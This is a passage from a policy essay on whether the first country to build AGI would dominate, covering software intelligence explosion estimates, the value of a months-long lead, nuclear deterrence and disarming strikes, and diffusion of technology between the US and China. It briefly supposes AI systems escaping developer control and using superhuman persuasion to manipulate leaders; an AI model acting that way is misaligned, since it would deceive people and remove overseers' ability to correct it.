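Researchers had more chips every year during the periods these estimates are based on, and some of the progress may have come from the added chips. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers with no additional chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, a range that includes the threshold.

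Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more pessimistic in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). On their assumptions, computing power contributes about two-thirds of the growth in research output and labour about one-third. Multiplying labour alone then brings only a third of the usual return, and *r* falls below 1. The same correction changes Forethought's original range for *r* from 1 to 4 to 0.3 to 1.3.

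Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. Automated researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully and learn from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its training compute. But researchers may have found many past improvements only because larger computers let them try new things. If so, they would run out of ideas faster once the number of chips stopped growing.

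Training also takes time, often several months for the most powerful models, and an AI cannot use its successor's abilities until the successor exists. Forethought thinks developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time.

Some economic models predict that capability would rise towards infinity within a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds that this cannot happen unless the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden expect a significant extra acceleration at about the time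 AI overtakes the best human scientists, though they acknowledge that their results depend heavily on guesswork.

The supply of chips would probably keep growing too. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Additional chips make acceleration more likely than it is in the models that assume a fixed supply, and they would most help the country that can buy them, currently the United States.

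### What happens to a four-month lead

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader and goes through exactly the same stages. The leader's first doubling takes four months. The table shows how many times as capable as the follower the leader is at three later points, depending on whether progress stays steady, accelerates or slows.

| Time that each doubling takes | After the leader's first doubling | After its fifth | After its ninth |
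|---|---|---|---|
| Always four months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A fifth less than the last | 2 | 4.4 | 17 |
| A quarter more than the last | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

With steady progress, the follower is always one doubling behind. In the accelerating case, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1.5, the leader fits more and more doublings into the same four months. It finishes its ninth doubling after a little over 17 months, when the follower has not quite finished its fifth. If progress slows, the four-month lead is worth fewer and fewer doublings, and the ratio falls towards 1.

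A ratio of 17 means the leader's software gets 17 times as much cognitive work out of the same chips. To reach that ratio, the leader has to complete the ninth doubling in about 20 days, including any training. If it cannot train and test a new model that quickly, the ratio stays lower, which is an example of Ord's point about the feedback loop.

Even if progress slows over time, the leader can also gain a large advantage for a while. In Forethought's example with an *r* of 0.7, the first doubling takes a month. A leader four months ahead would be about 7.6 times as capable as the follower when the follower automated its own research. Six months later, the ratio would be about 2.4. The leader's advantage would be greatest at the start, when it had had the least time to build anything with it.

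A real follower would go through the stages at a different speed from the leader. If a chip shortage made each of the follower's doublings take 25 per cent longer, it would finish its ninth about eight months after the leader instead of four. Theft would narrow the gap. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own acceleration and overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only the top level would keep out a determined, well-resourced state.

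Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether a large gap in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one actor to impose its will on all others. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a lead of a single level may not be enough at any point in the series. On this view, a country that reached AGI first would also have to get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals, and nobody knows whether a ratio of 4 or 17 would be enough.

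### The evidence of 2026

AI companies already use their own models heavily in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, its 2025 models beat the humans 50 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

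At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used for coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Simon Willison (2026) describes. Most of these figures measure how much AI the companies use. They are weaker evidence of how much faster the models improve, since a lab can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries.

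Cunningham and colleagues try to close that gap. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. In their model it can if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research plays the same role as Forethought's *r*. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points on Epoch's index. On these estimates, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

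They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a roughly fourfold increase. The product in the formula is then about 0.6 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5), below the threshold.

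This result could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would lower the product to about 0.3. But in one estimate they cite, algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs had still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the product would rise to about 1.2, enough for acceleration. Research inputs have probably grown faster than that, given OpenAI's hundredfold increase, so 1.2 may be too high.

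The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

More direct tests suggest that AI still finds the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The AI models started from a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 of computing power, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The test does not show what the same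 models could do on less-studied problems, and frontier training has many of these.

An acceleration could also be too narrow to bring dominance. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making an algorithm run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these tasks than across all useful abilities, at least in the near term. A country might then move years ahead in mathematics and programming but only slightly ahead in running a supply chain or planning a campaign. They also warn that if the acceleration spread to other abilities, small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power.

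Forecasters also disagree, partly because they are forecasting different things. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record, gave 8 per cent. All three estimates could be right, because an AI might automate research completely and still run into diminishing returns. According to Clark's *Import AI 473*, RAND concludes from this uncertainty that the United States should spend money now to keep several strategies open.

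### Stopping or containing the follower

Even in the accelerating example, the follower is never more than four months behind. If some physical limit stops progress after the ninth doubling, the leader reaches it after 17.3 months, when it is 17 times as capable as the follower. The follower reaches it after 21.3 months, and the two are equally capable again. Acceleration widens the gap in capability without giving the leader any more time, so a lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the follower or to limit what the follower can build.

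Aschenbrenner says that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere with China and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in exchange China would accept rules against its spread. He thinks China would agree because it would have no better option. But he also expects great pressure to attack a rival's data centres before the rival gets too far ahead, and a government that believed it was about to lose everything might attack before it negotiated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar objection, and add that an attacker would not need AGI to sabotage a data centre or hit it with a missile.

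In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say an American national project would have to stay ahead, avoid war, keep control of its own systems and then convert its advantage in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries. They treat the conversion as a separate problem with its own unanswered research questions. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, and they prefer an international halt. Their point about conversion does not depend on expecting extinction.

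Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that building AGI first would not end the contest, because a second powerful AI would still endanger the country that built the first. If a Chinese system could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally, the United States would have a serious problem, even if its own system were better. Washington would therefore need to contain China by keeping it from ever reaching certain capabilities. It would also need to verify that China had really given up, since a hidden project might later catch up or lose control of its AI in the rush. Beijing has the same interest in containing the United States.

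Adler accepts that an overwhelming lead might persuade China to yield, but he doubts that the United States can count on getting one. He recommends research into ways to verify that a country is not building powerful AI, and measures that make the rest of society harder to attack, which would make it matter less if a second country reached AGI.

One commenter replied that China has no reason to yield, and suggested that the two countries might instead stay close in capability by learning from each other's research, so that neither gained a great advantage. Other replies in the same discussion were that espionage and weak security could produce a similar but unstable balance, and that countries could develop powerful AI only through an international collaboration. Relying on parity would be safest if research did not accelerate, because acceleration can turn a small lead into a large gap,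 as in the second row of the table.

According to another reply, containment only makes sense as a worldwide ban, because nobody can defend against a superintelligence and a treaty between two countries would fail as soon as a third built one. On this view, the only alternative to a ban is a superintelligence with values that everyone could live with, and then it would hardly matter which country had built it. Adler, who did not reject a wider agreement, answered that he wanted people who favour a race to recognise what winning would require, because many of the same conditions would also help the two countries agree not to race. The clearest example is verification, which a victorious United States would need to make sure that China had stopped, and which both countries would need to trust each other if they agreed to stop.

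## Whether AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence

The country leading in AGI, whether the United States or China, would need some way to coerce a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from catching up. Both countries rely on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. As long as both have that ability, neither can try to conquer the other without risking its own cities, however good its AI becomes. Nuclear deterrence is therefore the hardest test of the claim that the first country to build AGI will dominate.

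Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if military capability leapt ahead very suddenly and the owner could undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. They assume for the sake of argument that this will happen, to show that a race would be dangerous even if its supporters were right.

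Aschenbrenner thinks AGI probably would overturn nuclear deterrence. In Situational Awareness, he describes an advantage "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He acknowledges that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could slow these developments, but doubts they would save a country without superintelligence.

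The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population, 2 per cent of China's and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. By the same reasoning, an economic boom driven by AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. Fearon applies this argument to superintelligence as well.

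The comparison is good evidence that greater wealth and numbers do not overcome nuclear deterrence. It is weaker evidence about whether technology could, because nobody has yet had a reliable way to find and destroy all of North Korea's weapons, and the dispute is whether AGI could provide one. North Korea can also hit Seoul with conventional missiles, as Fearon notes, so nuclear weapons are not its only deterrent to invasion.

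### What no intelligence could do

Fearon objects to assuming that AGI could do anything physics permits, because no policy could then protect anyone. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not send anything faster than light. If a general chose a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, a superintelligence could not predict the route before the order went out, because it would lack the measurements needed to predict the toss. It also could not predict whether it would rain in Beijing on a date many months away, because that depends on countless details that nobody can collect.

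A country can design its forces around these limits, for example by moving its launchers at random. A disarming strike would also happen only once, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day. An AGI could simulate a strike on an entire nuclear arsenal, but it could not check the simulation's assumptions.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to Fearon, who doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that we cannot yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. For example, people could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how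 humans might defeat them.

This warning against certainty is fair, but Rendall and colleagues are mainly concerned with losing control of AI, and they do not show that any particular method of disarmament would work. If nobody can foresee what a superintelligence could do, a country also cannot count on one to give it dominance.

### Finding and destroying every launcher

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in more detail against Fearon's conclusion, though without mentioning him. He argues that a disarming strike has so far been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine. In clear weather, satellites with lasers might find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones could then follow it. The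 radar satellites could also track mobile launchers on land. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to strike.

Fearon accepts that AGI could improve an attacker's chances. But the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt. The defender could hide weapons on the seabed, or station submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

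Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon draws on, makes the stronger argument, based on theoretical computer science, that poor information and complexity put finding every launcher beyond any computer, perhaps even a quantum one. An attacker has to combine radar images, sonar recordings, intercepted signals and other data into one picture, a task engineers call sensor fusion. It must work out which faint traces come from the same launcher and which come from decoys, fishing boats or waves, and the number of possible combinations grows explosively with the number of traces.

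Pimpale's drones could make the problem easier by providing better data. A drone that had followed a submarine out of port would not have to find it in a noisy ocean. Proofs of this kind also usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and an approximate solution might be good enough in an easier one. But the defender has a good deal of control over how hard the attacker's case is, and can add decoys to make it harder.

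### The odds of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each of a defender's *n* launchers, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 200 launchers and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, that is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all |
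|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 400 | 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 200 | 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble would pay. Let *π* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of success and *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, an attacker that cares only about average outcomes would strike if

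*V* > *D* × (1 − *π*) ÷ *π*

With a 13 per cent chance of success, the gain would have to be worth more than six times the damage from retaliation to justify an attempt, compared with a little over a fifth of that damage with an 82 per cent chance. But a government might refuse to accept an 18 per cent chance of losing several cities, whatever it stood to gain.

Better technology could therefore greatly change the odds, as Pimpale suggests. But the attacker would have to know its chance of destroying each launcher, and it could not test this. A government that believed this chance was 99.9 per cent, when it was really 99 per cent, would think the whole strike had an 82 per cent chance of success when it actually had 13 per cent. Fearon's point about untestable operations is strongest here, because a small error about each launcher produces a large error about the whole strike.

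The calculation also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. This would be false if a flaw in the attacker's satellites let many launchers survive together, or if the attack hit a command network that all 200 launchers shared. In the extreme case, a cyber attack would have a 99 per cent chance of disabling every launcher and a 1 per cent chance of disabling none. Each launcher would still have a 1 per cent chance of escaping, but the attacker's chance of complete success would rise from 13 per cent to 99 per cent.

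### Disabling the command network

Fearon answers that countries already keep their nuclear systems largely separate from outside networks and could separate them more strictly. They could protect messages that have to travel by radio by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Disabling communications would also work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the launchers or overthrow the government before the defender restored contact.

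*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a LessWrong post, expects AI to transform military technology but largely agrees with Fearon on this point. Command systems have so many backups that an attack might suppress decisions for only minutes or hours. Even that delay would help an attacker, which would no longer have to hit every launcher at the same moment. In response, the defender could arrange to retaliate without orders. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Such a system makes an attack on leaders or communications less useful but an accidental launch harder to stop.

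Armed forces may weaken their own defences by connecting more software to them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes AI systems becoming increasingly integrated with nuclear command, control and communications. Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to take over an early-warning system outright, but might use AI to find software flaws that let them delay or confuse it. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 km in ten minutes, so even a short delay could prevent the defender from launching before the missile landed.

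### Near-perfect missile defence

An imperfect strike and an imperfect missile defence can be much more dangerous together than either would be alone, because an attacker need not destroy every launcher if it can shoot down the missiles that survive. Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 200 launchers, each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of those missiles. Each launcher then has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a warhead through, and the chance that none does is 82 per cent.

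The main obstacle to missile defence so far has been cost. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a country can overwhelm a missile defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the other side still paid $1 million for a missile, the defender would have the advantage. That would take a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the price of an interceptor down to that of a missile.

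Even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult, judging by the accounts Pimpale cites for two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Between 31 and 51 per cent of their spending goes on producing what they sell, and the rest goes on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. Pimpale also expects savings in production. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

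Missile defence also requires many interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 in space to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch, because it would have to spread them around the planet. Pimpale envisions tens of thousands. At 1,600 per missile, 48,000 interceptors could stop 30 missiles launched together from one area, but China has about 600 warheads. Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors per missile might be enough, but making them would depend on robot factories that nobody has built.

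Fearon adds that a country does not need missiles to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia has responded to American missile defences partly by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, just as smugglers bring in large quantities of drugs. A defender with AGI might become much better at catching smugglers, but it could not be confident that it had caught them all. Hidden bombs would preserve deterrence but would be very dangerous, since someone might steal one or set it off by accident.

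### Manipulating leaders

Fearon is not sure what anyone could do if AGI can brainwash or blackmail an enemy's leaders, but adds that nuclear war might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. He thinks the nuclear revolution could end if one side achieved effective mind control before the other, but he does not expect this.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the possibility more seriously. It predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on ordinary people, but that leaders could protect themselves by consulting their own AI advisers, which they would trust more than a foreign system and which would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. If so, manipulation would work less well against China, which has advanced AI, than against countries without it.

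### Whether the defender has time to respond

The defender could possibly counter almost all of these threats, but it may not have time to build the countermeasures. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries generally take a very long time to modify strategic systems. If AI greatly accelerated an adversary's science, a country might be unable to repair weaknesses as fast as the adversary found them. Constant innovation could probably preserve the country's ability to retaliate, but it would risk a destabilising arms race.

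The attacker would also need time to build its defences. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reports that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for building Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, is three years. If China were seven months behind, as Epoch AI's average suggests, it would have AGI for more than two of those years. It could use that time to design decoys and build launchers, and its costs would also fall. If both countries cut their costs tenfold, an interceptor in Pimpale's illustration would still cost ten times as much as a missile.

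The post concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China even if it reached AGI first. It predicts that Russia, which has many more warheads but little AI industry, will become more vulnerable over time, and that smaller nuclear powers will be weaker still. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, also expect deterrence to survive, according to Rodriguez's interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). To disarm China, the United States would need either a lead lasting years or a method that required almost no construction. One such method is Aschenbrenner's idea of deactivating warheads remotely, but nobody has explained how that would work.

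### Coercion without disarmament

A country with better AI might get its way without removing its rival's nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a strategy of many small steps, none of them serious enough to justify nuclear war. The leading country could build overwhelming conventional forces, damage its rival's industry with deniable cyber attacks, and demand one concession at a time. But nobody can reliably predict which demand will go too far, because the rival's leader might put up with a great deal and then react violently to a minor insult.

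Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends heavily on which side cares more. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects a country's survival much better than it protects a remote island or a disputed border.

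He accepts that AGI could matter in these lesser conflicts. Better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could shut down its enemy's military communications while protecting its own might gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a time. But he expects AGI to favour the defender in most land battles, because attacking troops have to cross open ground while sensors and weapons become more accurate.

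Limited gains of this kind are much more plausible than a disarming strike, and they could be very important in a conflict over Taiwan. But China and the United States would still be able to destroy each other's cities, which is hard to reconcile with the total dominance Aschenbrenner describes.

### When leaders believe a disarming strike is possible

The belief that a disarming strike is possible could cause a war even if the belief is wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. If American officials announced that their satellites could now see every submarine, the Chinese government could not easily check whether its own submarines would survive, because neither side can rehearse the strike.

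The Chinese government might then put more missiles on alert, or plan to launch them as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. Either step would leave less time to recognise a false alarm. Pimpale expects reactions like these to begin before anyone has finished building the necessary satellites and interceptors. Rendall and colleagues also warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely, but he too worries about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first.

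Mueller does not think war is likely as a result. Deterrence has usually worked, and leaders tend to avoid wars they know to be very risky. He thinks smaller or secret attacks, including sabotage of a rival's AI projects, would be harder to deter than a major war. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. But he concedes that the American government has less influence over beliefs about AGI than the companies and individuals who promote it to attract investment.

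## How AGI would have to be turned into national power

As long as China and the United States can destroy each other's cities, a country that builds AGI first has to gain power in slower ways, by growing richer, winning influence abroad or strengthening its conventional forces. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how it might do so. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and concludes that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cost-effectively than the alternatives. If running an AGI to design a railway costs more than hiring engineers, for example, the country gains little from using it. Stokes thinks some attempts to turn AGI into national power could prove unworkable.

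### Five ways AGI could change the balance of power

Stokes describes five mechanisms, beginning with economic growth and greater productive capacity. Growth needs chips and electricity to run many copies of the AGI, companies willing to reorganise their work, and factories that can make what the AGI designs. The growth also has to last for years, because a country pays for armies and foreign aid out of its whole economy, and one good year adds little to the total.

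AGI could also help a country strengthen its influence over the information people abroad rely on, including news, search results and chatbot answers. This depends on having foreign users. If a government made its AI companies slant their models' answers, it would have little effect in a country where everyone used a rival's models, and users who noticed the slant might stop using the models.

New military capabilities need weapons, communications, trained crews, and a procurement system that delivers software before it is out of date. Hacking needs the least of this, so it would probably be the first military use of AGI to produce results.

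The two remaining mechanisms could weaken a country, at least for a time, even if it reaches AGI first. One is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend or can no longer be stopped. The country that builds AGI first would probably face this danger first, with the least experience of it. The other is the political effect of AGI at home and abroad, for instance if it puts many people out of work. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society, which would require money and a government that people trust.

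He also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This advice makes sense only if a country can recover from coming second.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that a general-purpose technology most benefits the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, whoever invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has so many uses that it eventually changes most industries.

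One of Ding's cases is the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Historians often explain economic leadership in this period by new industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment, but Germany dominated the manufacture of synthetic dyes. Ding credits American manufacturers' wider use of machine tools and interchangeable parts. These methods spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, whereas better dyes mainly helped industries that used dye. American colleges also trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who mattered more for spreading a technology than a few brilliant scientists because they could install and adapt the machines in one factory after another.

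The United States also had a huge domestic market, plentiful raw materials and millions of immigrants, so machine tools may not fully explain its rise. Ding's theory rests on only a few industrial revolutions, which makes it hard to separate one cause from another. But these cases are enough to show that the leading inventor doesn't always become the leading power.

Ding applies the theory to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024). Most assessments of Chinese technology count patents, scientific papers and research spending, which measure the capacity to innovate. Ding measures the capacity for diffusion by how many businesses use digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software, and by how widely people have access to and use information technology. China ranked 83rd on the International Telecommunication Union's index of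 access and use, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024). Ding compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which, like China, was much better at innovating than at spreading its innovations. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he also points to regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people.

Other writers who stress diffusion reach the opposite conclusion about China. An April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the economic advantage goes to whoever spreads AI across industries first, and that China is probably outpacing the United States. Its evidence includes the popularity of Chinese chatbots and downloads of Chinese models. Such totals tend to be large in a country of 1.4 billion people, whereas Ding measures how far a technology has spread through the economy. If Ding is right about China, the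 United States might benefit more from AGI even if China reached it first, once American companies had the technology too.

### Whether AGI would supply its own skilled labour

An AGI might be able to install itself, unlike machine tools. It could write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and do the work of engineers the company could not hire. Ding's theory depends heavily on the supply of skilled people, so a technology that supplies their skills could break the historical pattern.

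RAND has modelled the economic difference between two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, who still need the skills to use it. In "Agent World", which RAND associates with AGI, AI agents do tasks on their own at least as well as humans and can replicate themselves. Ding's history is a good guide to Tool World but a much weaker one to Agent World.

Aschenbrenner's forecast belongs firmly in Agent World. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that robots will automate physical labour as well, and thinks growth rates in the tens of percent a year are plausible. He says the leaders' economies would be far larger than those of the countries behind them within a decade at most. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* explores how a country could become dominant in this way without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. One of its two arguments is that growth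 might keep accelerating after AGI. If a larger economy grows faster, a small lead widens, as it does for software when *r* is above 1. RAND calls the result a decisive economic advantage, in which better AI, wider deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another until followers have almost no chance of catching up.

The simple calculation below shows what this route requires. It assumes that the leader starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, and can use AGI immediately, while economies without AGI grow by 3 per cent a year. The second column assumes that nobody else ever gets AGI, and the third that a follower gets it seven months later and then grows as fast as the leader.

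| Leader's growth per year | Time until the leader produces half of world output | Leader's lasting gain relative to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 114 years | 0.6% |
| 12% | 13 years | 5% |
| 30% | 4.7 years | 15% |

Elon Musk expects American growth to exceed 4 per cent next year, and Amodei has predicted 10 to 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). The last row represents Aschenbrenner's forecast. Even in that row, a seven-month head start makes the leader's economy only 15 per cent larger relative to the follower's than it would otherwise have been. The leader would outgrow the world only if its growth kept accelerating or the follower was much slower to put AGI to use.

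The Korea Times essay dismisses the high forecasts. It puts manufacturing, law and banking at about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity in all of them would raise total output by only 20 per cent (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 = 1.2). It predicts that AI will have little effect on productivity in care for children and the elderly, construction and hospitality. The arithmetic is correct, but the essay assumes AI stays out of most of the economy. An AGI could by definition do most cognitive work in every sector, including a building firm's scheduling, accounts and design. Laying bricks and bathing patients would still require robots or people, so the limit on growth depends largely on robotics.

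Supporters of the diffusion theory can also reply that skilled labour is only one of the things a country needs. An AGI may be able to work out how to automate a port, but it would still need cranes, electricity, accurate records and the port owner's permission. Bad data already spoils some companies' attempts to use AI. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School says that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed.

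AGI would also supply skills to any country that could obtain and run it, including one that got it months later. If both countries had as many artificial engineers as their computers could run, the outcome would depend less on human engineers and more on chips, power stations, factories and willingness to use the technology. The objection therefore weakens Ding's point about skills, but the country that invented AGI first would still not necessarily win.

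### What each country has to work with

By most accounts, the United States has far more computing capacity than China. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official. With equally capable and efficient models, American companies could run about seven times as many copies. But *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), by Yuxinyue Qian and Jun Liu, repeats figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, that give China 39 per cent and the United States 31 per cent. The estimates may differ because the first counts what companies control anywhere in the world and the second counts capacity inside each country, or because they treat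 older chips differently.

China's official computing total in 2025 was 1,590 exaflops (1.59 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second), according to People's Daily Online's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026). If that figure is measured at the usual precision for AI work, it equals the capacity of about 1.6 million H200 chips. The 600,000 chips that waited in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission would have added more than a third to that capacity. Spending also suggests the official Chinese comparison is too favourable to China. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about 12 times what Alibaba promised over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

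China's advantage in electricity is growing. According to the Cipher Brief article, China builds more new generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Much of this is solar and wind, which produce less electricity over a year than the same capacity in nuclear or coal plants. Even so, a country that can build power stations quickly is less likely to have chips it lacks the electricity to run.

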